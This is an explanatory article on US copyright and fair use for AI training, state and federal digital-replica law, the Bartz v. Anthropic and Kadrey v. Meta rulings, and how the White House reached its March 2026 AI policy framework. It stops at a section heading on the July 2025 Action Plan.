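# Copyright, AI training and likeness rights in the March 2026 White House AI framework

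## The law behind the dispute: copyright, fair use and rights in a voice or face

The National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence is a short list of legislative recommendations that the White House sent to Congress on March 20, 2026. Its seven policy areas include child safety, intellectual property, and overriding state AI laws with federal ones. According to the law firm Baker Botts's summary, *White House Publishes National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the administration says it believes that training AI models on copyrighted material is lawful, supports letting the courts decide, and asks Congress not to interfere. It also suggests that Congress protect people against unauthorized digital replicas, meaning realistic computer-made imitations of an identifiable person's voice or appearance.

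When a company uses a singer's recordings to build an AI system that sounds like her, American law treats the copying and the imitation separately, though she may see them as a single grievance. Copying the recordings falls under federal copyright law, which has one national statute and a flexible exception called fair use. Imitating her voice falls mostly under state laws, which differ a good deal.

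### What a developer copies, and when

Copyright gives the owner of a work exclusive rights, including the rights to reproduce it, distribute copies and prepare adaptations. Infringement means doing one of those things without permission or a legal excuse, so any analysis has to begin by identifying the copies.

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, predicts likely text from patterns in billions of written works. The U.S. Department of Justice describes three stages to examine in its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), a brief it filed that September in the copyright litigation against the AI company OpenAI. The department was arguing for fair use, but it took its account of the stages from an earlier ruling in the same litigation, and the account does not depend on which side is right.

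The first stage is acquisition, in which the developer collects and stores an enormous quantity of material, including whole articles and books. It may matter whether the developer bought a book or downloaded it from a pirate site. The second stage is training. The developer makes further copies of the stored works, converts the text into numbers that represent words and their relationships, and feeds these through the model, which learns patterns by adjusting its numerical settings. The last stage is output, when the model answers a user's request, subject to any filters the developer has installed. The answer may resemble no particular work, or it may match a newspaper article closely enough to be a new copy of it.

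A court might excuse a developer's training and still hold the company liable for acquiring pirated files to train on, or for an infringing paragraph that the model produces. The administration's statement that training is lawful concerns only the training itself. In the same framework, the White House accepts that creators deserve protection from outputs that infringe their work.

Copyright protects an author's expression, but never the facts, ideas or style it contains. No one owns the date of a battle or the structure of a sonnet that a model learns in training. But the developer had to copy the protected expression to extract these unprotected patterns, which is why much of the argument over training is about whether that copying was fair use.

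### Fair use

Judges created fair use, and Congress wrote it into the Copyright Act in 1976 as section 107. The section, printed in the U.S. Code as *Limitations on exclusive rights* (2008), gives examples of purposes that may qualify (criticism, comment, news reporting, teaching, scholarship, research) and four factors for a court to weigh. Defendants who raise fair use as a defense admit that they copied but argue that the copying was not infringement.

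1. *The purpose and character of the use.* What did the copier do with the work, and was it commercial? Copying for a new purpose, or with a new character, is "transformative" and favors fair use.
2. *The nature of the copyrighted work.* A novel or a song generally gets stronger protection than a compilation of facts.
3. *The amount taken,* in quantity and in importance, relative to the whole work.
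4. *The effect on the work's potential market or value.* Does the copying cost the owner sales or license fees?

There is no formula for weighing the fair use factors together. The House committee behind the 1976 act wrote that no general definition was possible, that each case "must be decided on its own facts", and that it did not want to freeze the doctrine during "a period of rapid technological change". It was thinking largely of the photocopier. Educators wanted a specific exemption for classroom copying. The committee refused, but its report included guidelines that educators had negotiated with authors and publishers. Under these, a teacher could hand out a complete poem of fewer than 250 words, or a prose excerpt of up to 1,000 words or a tenth of the work, whichever was less. These amounts were a minimum, so copying more could still be fair use. People who now want Congress to write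 a firm rule for AI training, in either direction, are asking for the kind of rule it did not give schools.

Courts also judge fair use case by case because the same act of copying can be fair for one purpose and unfair for another. In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), the Supreme Court found that taping television programs to watch at home was fair use, but warned that reselling the tapes might not be. When authors sued Google for scanning their books, a federal appeals court separately examined the search function, the short snippets on display and the digital copies that went to libraries. It approved all three, but could have ruled differently on each. The question of whether AI training is fair use may therefore have no single answer. A court could treat a model built to sort medical notes differently from one built to write news summaries from a newspaper's archive, even if the engineering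 is much the same.

Purpose and market effect usually matter most. The Supreme Court called market effect "undoubtedly the single most important" factor in 1985, then also stressed purpose in a 1994 case about a rap parody. CALI's *Fair Use*, a chapter of a copyright casebook, also singles out these two. The appeals court in the Google case explained that the more a copier's purpose differs from the author's, the less likely the copy is to substitute for the original. A defendant can win even when the other two factors look unfavorable, as Google did after copying entire books.

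Purpose and market effect are less closely connected with generative AI. A developer's purpose in training a model is very different from a novelist's in writing a novel, but the model may produce books that compete with the novelist's. The purpose then favors fair use, while the market effect, on one view, weighs against it. Federal judges had disagreed about this before the White House took its position.

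### Why copyright does not cover a voice or a face

Copyright protects original works of authorship fixed in a tangible form, such as a photograph or a recording, but a person is not a work. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 1* (2024) collects the main cases. In the best known, *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), a federal appeals court wrote, "A voice is not copyrightable. The sounds are not 'fixed.'" The same court later applied this reasoning to names and likenesses. The copyright in a photograph may belong to someone other than the person in it, who then cannot use copyright to stop others from copying it.

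In April 2023, "Heart on My Sleeve", a song with AI imitations of the singers Drake and The Weeknd, drew more than fifteen million views on social media. Neither man had known about the song before its release. In a simpler hypothetical case, a producer writes a new song, sings it himself, and uses software to convert his vocal into a famous singer's voice without asking her.

The composition, the tune and words, belongs to the producer because he wrote it. If he had borrowed an existing song, its songwriter or music publisher would hold that copyright and could object. The recording is a separate work with its own copyright. Under Section 114 of the Copyright Act, *Scope of exclusive rights in sound recordings* in the U.S. Code, an on-demand streaming service needs permission for both the song and the recording. The producer probably owns the new recording too, at least to the extent that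 he is its author. If he had typed a prompt and let a machine do everything, possibly nobody would own the result. An appeals court held in 2025 that a copyrighted work needs a human author, according to Newsweek reporter Lauren Giella in *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* (2026).

The famous singer's record label owns her earlier recordings, but the resemblance alone gives it no claim. Under section 114(b), the owner of a recording controls copies that recapture its "actual sounds". A new recording made entirely of other, independently recorded sounds does not infringe, however close the imitation. The House committee's notes, reprinted in the U.S. Code (1994), apply this even to a performer who sets out to simulate another "as exactly as possible", though Congress was thinking of human mimics. The label would have a better case if the software had spliced in fragments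 of her old vocals, or if someone had copied her albums to train it. The second would be an ordinary training claim, which belongs to whoever owns the albums, and the likely defense would be fair use.

The singer herself has a claim under state law. In *Midler*, Ford licensed a song for a commercial and had the singer Bette Midler's voice imitated on it. The court held that deliberately imitating a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product is a wrong under California law. Jennifer Rothman, a law professor who specializes in the field, told the Copyright Office that Drake and The Weeknd would have "straightforward lawsuits" of this general kind, jurisdictional hurdles aside.

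Ford was selling cars, but the producer is selling only a song, and many state laws cover only advertising and merchandise. Some defendants also argue that section 114(b), by permitting sound-alike recordings, preempts (displaces) any state law that forbids them. A federal court in Michigan accepted a preemption argument in 2008 and dismissed a rock band's claim over its "distinctive sound" in a video game. The federal appeals court that covers California has twice rejected such an argument, and the Copyright Office agrees with the appeals court. The office reasons that a voice is outside the subject matter of copyright, so a limit on copyright cannot take away rights in a voice. It also says the sound in the Michigan case was really that of one copyrighted song. This seems the better reading, but the office still thought the doubt serious enough to ask Congress to remove it expressly.

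A claim for false endorsement under federal trademark law is a partial alternative. The singer would have to show that consumers are likely to think she approved of the track or was connected with it. A star might be able to show this, but a session vocalist probably could not.

### The state right of publicity and the newer replica laws

The singer's claim rests on the right of publicity, the right to control commercial use of one's name, voice or likeness. It grew out of privacy law, and a federal appeals court named it in 1953 in a dispute over baseball players' pictures. Most states now recognize it in some form. The Copyright Office's 2024 survey listed Alaska, Kansas, Maryland and North Carolina among the states with no such right in statute or case law.

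The scope of the right varies widely in other states. California's version was broad enough for the game-show host Vanna White to bring a claim over an advertisement that showed a robot in a blonde wig turning letters. Some states protect only people whose identity has commercial value, and some don't cover the voice. Twenty-seven states extended the right past death, for 20 years in Virginia, 100 years in Indiana, and as long as someone keeps exploiting it in Tennessee. The right usually covers only commercial use, which excludes many uses of deepfakes.

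Several states have since written rules for replicas in particular, and they have gone about it in different ways.

Tennessee went furthest with its ELVIS Act (the Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act), which the General Assembly passed as *House Bill No. 2091* (2024) and which took effect on July 1, 2024. The act defines a voice as a sound readily identifiable with a particular individual, whether real or simulated. It follows the traditional rule that a person can be liable for using someone's voice or likeness in advertising or fundraising without consent. It also creates liability for making a voice or likeness available to the public while knowing that the individual did not authorize it, even without a commercial purpose. Liability extends to distributing a tool whose primary purpose or function is to produce a particular person's voice or likeness without authorization.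 A record label with an exclusive contract may sue on its artist's behalf. In the example above, Tennessee law could therefore give a claim against the producer and perhaps against the maker of the voice software, and the label could sue even though it had no copyright claim.

Rothman objected to the bill before the governor signed it. In *Tennessee Legislature Sends Right of Publicity Bill to Governor's Desk*, on her Right of Publicity Roadmap, she pointed out that the ban on making a voice or likeness available is not limited to any context, and so seems to cover news reporting, documentaries, films and books. The act does list exceptions for news, criticism, satire and similar uses, and calls them "fair use", though they are unrelated to section 107. They apply only "to the extent" that the First Amendment protects the use. The exceptions therefore give a documentary maker little protection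 beyond what the Constitution already provides, and the documentary maker would have to litigate the First Amendment question to find out whether they apply.

California passed two narrower laws in September 2024. Under the California Legislature's *AB-2602 Contracts against public policy* (2024), a contract term that lets a company use a replica for work the person would otherwise have done in person is unenforceable only if it lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses and the person had neither a lawyer negotiating the replica rights nor a union agreement that addresses them. A well-represented actor can therefore still sign such a term. The California Legislature's *California AB 1836* (2024) requires consent from the heirs or other rights holders before anyone uses a replica of a deceased personality in a film, show or sound recording. Damages start at $10,000, the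 right lasts 70 years after death, and there are exceptions for news, commentary, parody and biographical works. Neither law would help the living singer whose voice the producer cloned, so she would have to rely on older California law, such as *Midler*.

New York's replica statute protects only the dead. Section 50-f of the state's Civil Rights Law has been in effect since 2021, and the underlying right lasts 40 years, according to the Right of Publicity Roadmap's *New York*. To count as a "deceased performer" under N.Y. Civil Rights Law's *Right of publicity*, a person must have lived in the state at death and have regularly acted, sung, danced or played an instrument for a living. The original text covered replicas in scripted audiovisual works and live musical performances, and only where the use was likely to deceive the public. Legislators have since removed the deception requirement.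 Under amendments effective December 11, 2025, replicas in sound recordings also require the heirs' consent, according to the law firm Katten's *Fashion and entertainment professionals take note*. On the same day, the governor signed a separate law on "synthetic performers" in advertising, which requires disclosure rather than consent. Since June 9, 2026, advertisers have had to conspicuously disclose certain digitally created human images, with penalties of $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one, according to Cooley's *New York Enacts ‘Synthetic Performer’ Disclosure Law for Advertisements* (2026).

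### Federal law on replicas, and the Copyright Office's advice

The federal Take It Down Act deals with one kind of replica, intimate deepfakes. The bill senators introduced in June 2024 would have made it a crime to publish, or threaten to publish, intimate imagery of people without their consent. Baker Botts describes the enacted law as addressing deepfake abuse of children and adults. The Copyright Office cites a 2023 count in which sexual imagery made up 98 percent of deepfake videos online. The act gives singers no general right over their voices, and it does not cover cloned pop songs.

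The Copyright Office had recommended something much wider in July 2024. It had asked the public about replicas in August 2023 and received roughly a thousand comments on them, over 90 percent from individuals and most in favor of a federal law. The office concluded that new legislation was "urgently needed" because state laws left too many gaps and each federal law that might apply had been written for a narrower problem.

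The office proposed a right that would belong to everyone, famous or not, and last at least for life. Liability would require distributing a replica, not just making one, and actual knowledge that it was unauthorized. The use would not have to be commercial. People could license the right but not sell it outright. The office preferred to protect free speech by having courts balance the interests in each case, rather than by exempting fixed categories of works as many state laws do. It declined to recommend protection for artistic style, though many artists had asked for it.

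Commenters disagreed about whether federal law should replace state law. The Motion Picture Association, which represents the big studios, wanted it to replace state rules on replicas for uniformity. SAG-AFTRA, the union of screen actors and other performers, wanted a federal floor that states could exceed. The office advised against preemption, partly because people in states with broader rights would lose them. A federal law that replaced state law might abolish Tennessee's liability for software makers, which would remain under a law that only added to state law. The NO FAKES Act, a bipartisan bill to create a federal replica right, was then only a discussion draft.

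### Who can change what

The Copyright Office advises Congress and cannot create rights. Courts decide how section 107 applies to a particular developer and use, but only Congress can amend it, and it can do so if it disagrees with their rulings. Only Congress can establish a national right over replicas, and it can also override state replica laws. States can keep passing those laws until it does, but they cannot change federal copyright law.

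The White House has limited direct power over this area of law. A president can urge Congress to pass a bill, then sign or veto it. Under 28 U.S.C. § 517, the Justice Department can also argue for the interests of the United States in a pending lawsuit, as it did with its brief in the OpenAI litigation, but the judge is free to disagree. Baker Botts wrote that the administration's stated belief gives AI developers "a degree of political cover" but lacks the force of law or precedent. In late November 2026, Giella reported that the federal courts had still not settled the fair use question.

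If Congress does not act, courts will keep deciding copyright disputes over AI training under the existing statute. But there is no general federal right against digital replicas of a person's voice or face, and until Congress creates one, a singer whose voice is cloned has whatever protection her state gives her.

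## What judges and the Copyright Office had said about AI training before March 2026

When the White House asked Congress to leave AI training to the courts, two judges in the same California federal court had already ruled that training a large language model on copyrighted books was fair use. They issued their rulings two days apart in June 2025, but disagreed about what counts as harm to an author. The second judge thought the first had given too little weight to the most important factor, and he predicted that developers would often lose future cases. The Copyright Office had taken a view closer to the second judge's in May 2025.

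### Bartz v. Anthropic: three uses of the same books

Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, began collecting books in early 2021, when one of its founders downloaded a set of 196,640 pirated books. The founder then downloaded at least five million copies from the pirate site Library Genesis (LibGen), and in 2022 the company took at least two million more from another site, the Pirate Library Mirror. Anthropic later grew less keen on training with pirated books "for legal reasons", and in 2024 it hired the former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project. He sent an email or two to major publishers about licenses, let the conversations lapse, and bought millions of print books instead, many of them used. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper. Anthropic put all the pirated and scanned books into a central library that it planned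 to keep forever, and its engineers chose books from it to train particular models.

The novelist Andrea Bartz and two nonfiction writers, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued Anthropic in August 2024. Anthropic argued that it had copied their books for a single purpose, training. In his *Order on Fair Use* (2025), Judge William Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California found three uses and applied the four fair use factors to each.

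| Use | Purpose | Nature of the work | Amount taken | Market effect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training models | For fair use | Against | For | For | Fair use |
| Scanning purchased books to replace the paper | For | Against | For | Neutral | Fair use |
| Keeping pirated books in a library | Against | Against | Against | Against | Not fair use |

Alsup accepted the authors' claims that Anthropic had picked their books for the quality of the writing and that its models had memorized the books thoroughly enough to recite them. He still called the use of the books for training "quintessentially transformative". Anthropic had copied them to work out statistical relationships between fragments of text, so that a model could write something new. Software filtered the model's output before it reached the public, and the authors did not claim that Claude had ever given a user an infringing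 copy. Alsup wrote that the case would have been different if it had.

The authors replied that training a model is like teaching a person to read and write, and that they should be able to refuse. Alsup used the comparison against them, reasoning that people may have to pay to get a book but don't pay again each time they remember it or draw on it in their own writing. The authors also cited *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, a ruling from Delaware against an AI developer, but Alsup did not follow it because the tool in that case searched for court opinions and did not write anything.

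The amount of copying did not change Alsup's mind, although Anthropic had copied whole books and could have trained its models without these ones. He asked only whether using the books was reasonably necessary. He thought it was, since a model needs billions of words, and particularly since none of the text reached the public.

The Copyright Alliance, which represents creators and copyright owners, objected in *Fair Use Decision Fumbles Training Analysis but Sends Clear Piracy Message* that Alsup had decided at the start that training was transformative and let that conclusion control the other fair use factors. It also thought he had barely explained why training was transformative, beyond comparing the model to a reader who hopes to become a writer. Alsup also cited the absence of infringing outputs, but that concerns what happens after training and would not help a developer whose filters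 failed.

The scanned books were easier to decide. Anthropic had bought each print copy and was entitled to keep it. It replaced each copy with one searchable file, which it did not share outside the company. Alsup found this to be fair use for that reason alone, whether or not anyone later trained a model on the file.

Alsup treated the pirated books as a separate use because Anthropic did not train on all of them and kept copies even after deciding never to train on them again. In his view, the company had acquired them to build a general-purpose library, which other people have to pay for, and each download replaced a sale. He reasoned that a later transformative use of some of the books could not excuse taking all of them, and that buying a copy afterwards would not undo the infringement, though it might reduce the damages. He also doubted that piracy could ever be justified when the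 developer could have bought the book, even if it trained on the file at once and then deleted it, but he did not rest his decision on that point. He ordered a trial on the pirated library.

### How the pirated library led to a $1.5 billion settlement

A copyright owner who wins can often choose statutory damages, an amount per work within limits set by Congress, without having to prove what the infringement cost. The notice sent to authors in the case against Anthropic gave the range as $200 to $150,000 per work. The case became a class action in July 2025, with a trial due in December, according to *Copyright Claimholders’ Class Action Against Anthropic*, a page by Lieff Cabraser, one of the two law firms for the authors. The class eventually covered 482,460 works, so the maximum damages would have been about $72 billion.

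The parties reached a deal in late August 2025 under which Anthropic would pay $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 per work before costs and fees. Alsup gave preliminary approval on September 25, saying, "I don't see how you can get a better deal," according to Courthouse News. The settlement had only preliminary approval when the White House published its framework. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case, gave final approval on July 20, 2026, in the *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California. The settlement is the largest known in an American copyright case, according to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026).

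Some authors told Martínez-Olguín that $3,000 was too little when the maximum was $150,000. She answered that they might have lost at trial, and that even if they had won, the award could have been overturned on appeal. Courts have warned that enormous statutory awards to a large class may violate due process. The payment was also four times the usual minimum of $750. By April 2026 authors and publishers had claimed 91.3 percent of the works, and the owners of only 1,802 works had validly opted out by the deadline.

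Many authors whose books Anthropic had downloaded got nothing from the settlement, because the class covered only books that had an ISBN or Amazon identifier and whose owners had registered the copyright in time. The seven million downloads also included duplicates. Authors outside the class kept their right to sue. Class members gave up claims over Anthropic's past acquisition and copying of the listed books, but kept claims over Claude's outputs and over anything the company did from August 25, 2025 onward.

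Alsup had already ruled for Anthropic on training when the company settled, and the trial was to be about the pirated library. News reports still often describe the settlement money as compensation for training. The Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026), for example, describes Anthropic as paying authors after using pirated copies to train Claude. Anthropic stated in the settlement that it had not trained any commercially released model on the LibGen or Pirate Library Mirror collections. The statement does not cover its other models, and Alsup had found that Anthropic trained some models on parts of both collections. The Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* explains that Anthropic must destroy the pirated files but not its models. Several authors asked for more, including a licensing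 scheme and the deletion of models, and Martínez-Olguín held that this went beyond the settlement.

The settlement gives developers a strong reason to obtain books lawfully, but it does not require them to buy a license for training. Under Alsup's ruling, they could buy used print books, scan them and train on the scans.

### Kadrey v. Meta: a win for the developer, with a warning

Two days after Alsup's order, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court decided *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025). Thirteen authors, among them the comedian Sarah Silverman and the novelist Junot Díaz, had sued Meta for using their books to train its Llama models. Meta had tried to buy licenses, and its head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million. But the company found that individual authors, rather than publishers, generally owned the rights it needed, and only one publisher named a price. In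 spring 2023, after the matter reached Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, the company decided to train on books from LibGen instead.

Chhabria agreed with Alsup that training was highly transformative and that copying whole books was reasonable for that purpose. He also agreed that the second factor favored the authors, though it rarely matters much. He considered the remaining factor, market effect, the most important, and he identified three ways training might damage the market for a book.

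1. *The model might reproduce the book.* Llama did not, to any useful extent. Even with prompts designed to extract memorized text, neither side's expert could get more than 50 words and punctuation marks from any of the authors' books.
2. *The author might lose license fees for training.* Chhabria refused to count these. Anyone who makes a fair use without paying deprives the owner of a fee that the owner would have liked to charge. If that loss counted, the owner would win the fourth factor every time, and so the argument is circular.
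3. *The model might produce a flood of competing books.* This is market dilution, and he thought it would often be enough for authors to win.

Chhabria built the dilution theory from the purpose of copyright, which is to preserve people's incentive to create. The Supreme Court has said that the only relevant harm under the fourth factor is "market substitution", meaning people obtain the copier's product in place of the original. Sales lost to a harsh review therefore don't count. But Chhabria reasoned that a reader who buys a machine-written romance instead of a human-written one has made a substitution, even if the two books share no sentences. Courts had seldom worried about such indirect competition because a typical defendant makes one new work, which can't do much damage by itself. A language model can help produce millions of works with very little time or effort.

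Meta argued that only infringing outputs should count, and that copyright law permits legitimate competition. It relied on older cases in which video game companies copied a console maker's code to learn how to make compatible products. Chhabria distinguished those cases because the companies needed only the functional parts of the code, while a language model learns from an author's expressive choices of words and word order and becomes a better competitor as a result.

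He expected the harm to vary by author. Machine-made books probably would not hurt Agatha Christie's sales, but they might keep the next Agatha Christie from being noticed. He thought news articles, gardening guides and typical romance or spy novels were more exposed than memoirs, which people read because of who wrote them. He said the right comparison was with a world where language models exist but were not trained on copyrighted books. A model trained only on books whose copyright has expired might also flood the market, and an author could not blame copyright infringement for that part of the harm.

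Meta won because the thirteen authors had hardly argued dilution. They did not mention it in their complaint or in their own motion for judgment. One of their experts briefly discussed reports of AI-generated books on Amazon, but did not show that Llama could write such books or that those books competed with the plaintiffs' work. An expert for Meta found no discernible effect on the authors' sales after Meta released Llama 3. A defendant normally has to prove fair use, but Meta had offered some evidence of no harm, and the authors had answered it only with speculation.

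Chhabria stressed that his ruling bound only the thirteen authors who had sued, since the case was not a class action, and he wrote that they had "made the wrong arguments". If they had offered any evidence of dilution that a jury could use, he would have sent the question to trial. He thought that training on protected works without permission would be illegal in most cases, and he dismissed the claim that this would stop AI development. Meta expected $460 billion to $1.4 trillion in revenue from generative AI over ten years, so he reasoned that it could pay for licenses or use books that are out of copyright. He allowed that some developers might still win, such as a nonprofit training a model for medical research.

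These predictions are dicta, remarks that a judge did not need in order to decide the case. Another judge can adopt the reasoning but does not have to follow it. The Authors Alliance's *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now, but Court Leaves Door Open* (2025) therefore described the authors' claim as failing "at least for now".

### A romance novelist before each judge

Suppose a developer buys paperback romances by a novelist with a modest following, scans them, and trains a model on them and a great deal of other text. People then use the model to write romances with the same sort of plot, which they sell online for less than the novelist's books. None of the new books copies her sentences or characters.

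She can sue over the copies the developer made for training, and would offer the new, competing romances as evidence of the harm those copies did. She cannot sue over the romances themselves because they contain nothing of hers that copyright protects.

The plaintiffs in *Bartz* predicted an explosion of competing works. Judge Alsup assumed they were right, but compared this to the result of "training schoolchildren to write well". He reasoned that copyright law exists to encourage original work and does not protect authors from competition. Because his objection was legal, better evidence of lost sales could not have overcome it.

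Chhabria would let the novelist try to prove her loss. He called Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren "inapt" because teaching children to write is nothing like building a product with which one person can generate countless books. But even if her income fell by half in the year after the model came out, she would have to show that people were using this model, rather than another, to write romances, and that readers were buying them in place of hers. She would also have to show that the model did more damage because its developer had trained it on copyrighted books. That might be the hardest part, since the natural test is to train a second model without those books and compare the two, which the developer could do far more easily than she could.

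Neither judge would give her anything for the license fee she might have charged.

If the developer instead pirated her books and kept them in a permanent library, Alsup would hold it liable for the library but still approve the training. Chhabria judged Meta's downloads by their eventual purpose, so he would probably treat the downloading and training together, and she might win on both or lose on both. He thought piracy could matter in other ways, for example if the downloads had helped keep the pirate sites running, but the plaintiffs had no evidence of this. A novelist whose book was pirated but who had no proof of lost sales would do better before Alsup, while Chhabria would be the better judge for one whose book was purchased and who had excellent proof of lost sales.

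Chhabria seems right that the schoolchildren are a poor comparison. A child who reads a library book makes no copy of it, whereas the developer made many copies and needs a defense. The number of competing works also affects whether people can still earn a living by writing. But Alsup's objection to the theory is stronger than his analogy. Copyright deliberately leaves plots, genres and styles free for other writers to use, and the dilution theory would let an author object to copying because it helped other people use them. Chhabria acknowledged that this kind of harm had never made a difference in an earlier case. The Justice Department would attack the theory in its September 2026 brief.

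### The Copyright Office's report of May 2025

The Copyright Office had endorsed the dilution theory before either judge ruled. On May 9, 2025, in response to inquiries from Congress, it released a "pre-publication version" of *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025), its report on generative AI training, and said it expected no substantive changes in the final version. The Trump administration dismissed the head of the office the next day, as the law firm Cline Williams noted in *U.S. Copyright Office Releases Part Three in Series on Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

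On the first factor, the office thought that training a general-purpose model on a large and varied collection would often be transformative, but that how transformative depended on what the developer did with the model. Its range ran from training for research, the most transformative, to training a model to produce outputs much like the works it learned from. The office rejected the argument that, because a machine does not read for the expression, training is always transformative. It also rejected the comparison with human learning, because people remember what they read imperfectly, while a developer works from perfect copies and its model can produce text faster than any person. The office thought that knowingly using pirated works should count against a developer but not decide the case, a position between Alsup's broadest remarks on piracy and Chhabria's approach.

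On the second factor, the office noted that fair use is harder to justify for creative or unpublished works. On the third, it said that copying entire works weighs against developers, but less so if they need complete works and have effective safeguards to stop the model from reproducing them.

The office recognized lost sales, dilution and lost licensing as market harms under the fourth factor. It acknowledged that dilution was new to the courts. But section 107 refers to the "effect" of a use on the market without limiting this to the effect of infringing copies, and the office thought the speed and scale of AI output posed a serious risk of dilution. It counted outputs that imitate an author's style as part of that risk, even though copyright does not protect style.

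On licensing, the office was more favorable to authors than the two judges later were. It would count lost fees against fair use where developers can already buy training licenses or where a market for them is likely to develop. The romance novelist could therefore point to a lost fee that both judges would ignore, provided that someone was selling such licenses for novels or could realistically start.

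The Copyright Office did not conclude that training as a whole was lawful or unlawful. It thought some research uses would probably be fair, but said that using vast numbers of works commercially to make competing content goes beyond fair use, especially if the developer obtained the works illegally. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler observed in *US Copyright Office Releases Long-Awaited Report on Generative AI Training* that much of the office's report deals with weaknesses in developers' favorite arguments.

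Even so, the office did not ask Congress to make developers pay. Cline Williams reported that the office saw some merit in government intervention but preferred to encourage the market to work out its own licensing arrangements. If the market failed for particular kinds of works, the office suggested considering extended collective licensing, under which an organization can license a whole category of works, except those whose owners opt out. That would address the difficulty Meta had in licensing works whose rights were scattered among thousands of individual authors. But whether waiting for the market works depends partly on the courts, because developers have little reason to buy licenses if judges keep ruling that they don't need them.

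### What was still undecided in March 2026

An exact count of the copyright suits pending against AI companies in March 2026 is hard to give, but in July 2026 Reuters described the Anthropic case as one of dozens that authors and other copyright owners had brought.

The two California rulings could not decide those cases, because a federal trial judge's decision binds the parties but not other judges, even in the same courthouse. That is why Alsup and Chhabria could disagree within two days. Only an appeals court can set a rule for the trial courts in its region, and only the Supreme Court can set one for the whole country. Anthropic had asked the appeals court for California to review the class action, but it settled before the court could rule. The settlement also ended any prospect of an appeal from Alsup's decision on training.

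Both cases were also limited to books, and neither group of authors showed that the chatbot gave users substantial passages from their work. A newspaper or record label with evidence of copied outputs would have a stronger claim under either judge's reasoning. An appeal was already pending in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, but the tool in that case did not generate text, so a decision there might not resolve whether training a chatbot is fair use.

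## How the administration reached its position, January 2025 to March 2026

The White House took fourteen months to set out its own view in a formal policy document, while judges were working out how fair use applies to AI training. On January 23, 2025, three days after returning to office, President Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). In it, he gave a group of senior advisers 180 days to write an "action plan" for keeping the United States dominant in AI. The order does not mention copyright.

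The subject came up two weeks later, when the government asked the public what the plan should contain. The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information* (2025) listed intellectual property among about twenty possible topics, limited each response to fifteen pages, and set a deadline of March 15. The federal office that handled the responses posted 10,068 of them in an archive, NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to*.

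### What developers and creators asked for

On March 13, OpenAI (2025) sent proposals that asked the government, under the heading of a "freedom to learn", to preserve the ability of American models to learn from copyrighted material. Its main argument was that restrictions at home would put American laboratories at a disadvantage and do little for authors, because Chinese developers probably had the same data already and were unlikely to respect other countries' copyright rules. It also said that the United States does not "clearly protect AI training by statute".

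OpenAI also maintained that its training was fair use under existing law. According to TechSpot, the company argued that its models extract patterns from works to create something new, without eroding the works' commercial value. If that was right, OpenAI did not need a new law, but it had much to gain from certainty, because in March 2025 no American court had yet ruled on that question for a model that generates text. The argument about China was better suited to politicians than to judges, since none of the four fair use factors concerns foreign competition.

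Google filed a twelve-page paper the same day, backing copyright exceptions that allow training on "copyrighted, publicly available material", as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. Google described the effect on rights holders as insignificant and complained about long and unpredictable negotiations with data owners. It thought it already had the exception. MLex's *Google seeks AI investment, adoption from US government* (2025) summarized the company as arguing for "continued" fair use, while Engadget's *OpenAI and Google ask for a government exemption* presented both companies as requesting an exemption, which only Congress could have granted.

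Creators and copyright owners also presented themselves as defenders of existing law. The Copyright Alliance's *Request for Information* (2025) urged the administration to respect "longstanding copyright laws". AI Progress (2025), a coalition that included OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, stressed the "essential role of existing United States copyright law". The two sides disagreed about what that law required. The Authors Guild, which represents writers, wanted developers to license books. More than 400 people in film, television and music, including Ben Stiller, Cate Blanchett and Paul McCartney, signed a letter against any special exemption for AI companies. They argued that the companies could afford to negotiate licenses like everyone else, and that leadership in AI should not come at the expense of the creative industries.

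### The removal of the Register of Copyrights

The Copyright Office was more sympathetic to creators than the developers had hoped. Techdirt's *The U.S. Copyright Office's Draft Report On AI Training Errs* argued that the office had put "a thumb on the scale" for copyright owners. The report came out on May 9, 2025, during a purge at the Library of Congress, of which the office is a part. Trump had dismissed the Librarian of Congress, Carla Hayden, the day before. On May 10 a White House aide emailed Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights and head of the office, to tell her that her position was terminated immediately, without giving a reason.

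Joseph Morelle, a Democratic congressman on the committee that oversees the Library, said the timing was "surely no coincidence". He accused Trump of punishing Perlmutter for refusing to go along with Elon Musk's wish to train AI on copyrighted works. Musk, who owned an AI company, was advising Trump at the time. Morelle inferred the motive from the dates and Musk's interests.

The timing suggests that the report may have prompted Perlmutter's dismissal, but other explanations also fit. Hayden was dismissed before the report appeared, and the White House press secretary attributed her dismissal to diversity programs and unsuitable children's books. Hayden had appointed Perlmutter, who may simply have been next in a change of leadership. Perlmutter may also have expected to be dismissed and hurried the report out first, which would help explain why the office released it as a "pre-publication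 version".

Perlmutter sued on May 22. The Librarian appoints the Register by statute, and she argued that only a lawfully appointed Librarian could remove her. She also argued that Trump had no power to install Todd Blanche, the deputy attorney general, as acting Librarian. In July a trial judge declined to protect her position while the case continued, but a federal appeals court in Washington granted that protection on September 10, by two votes to one. The majority took seriously her allegation that Trump had removed her because of her advice to Congress, though no court had held a trial on his motive. The administration took the dispute to the Supreme Court, which in January 2026 put off its decision until it had ruled in two other cases about the president's power to remove officials, leaving the appeals court's order in force.

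### The Action Plan and Trump's remarks in July 2025

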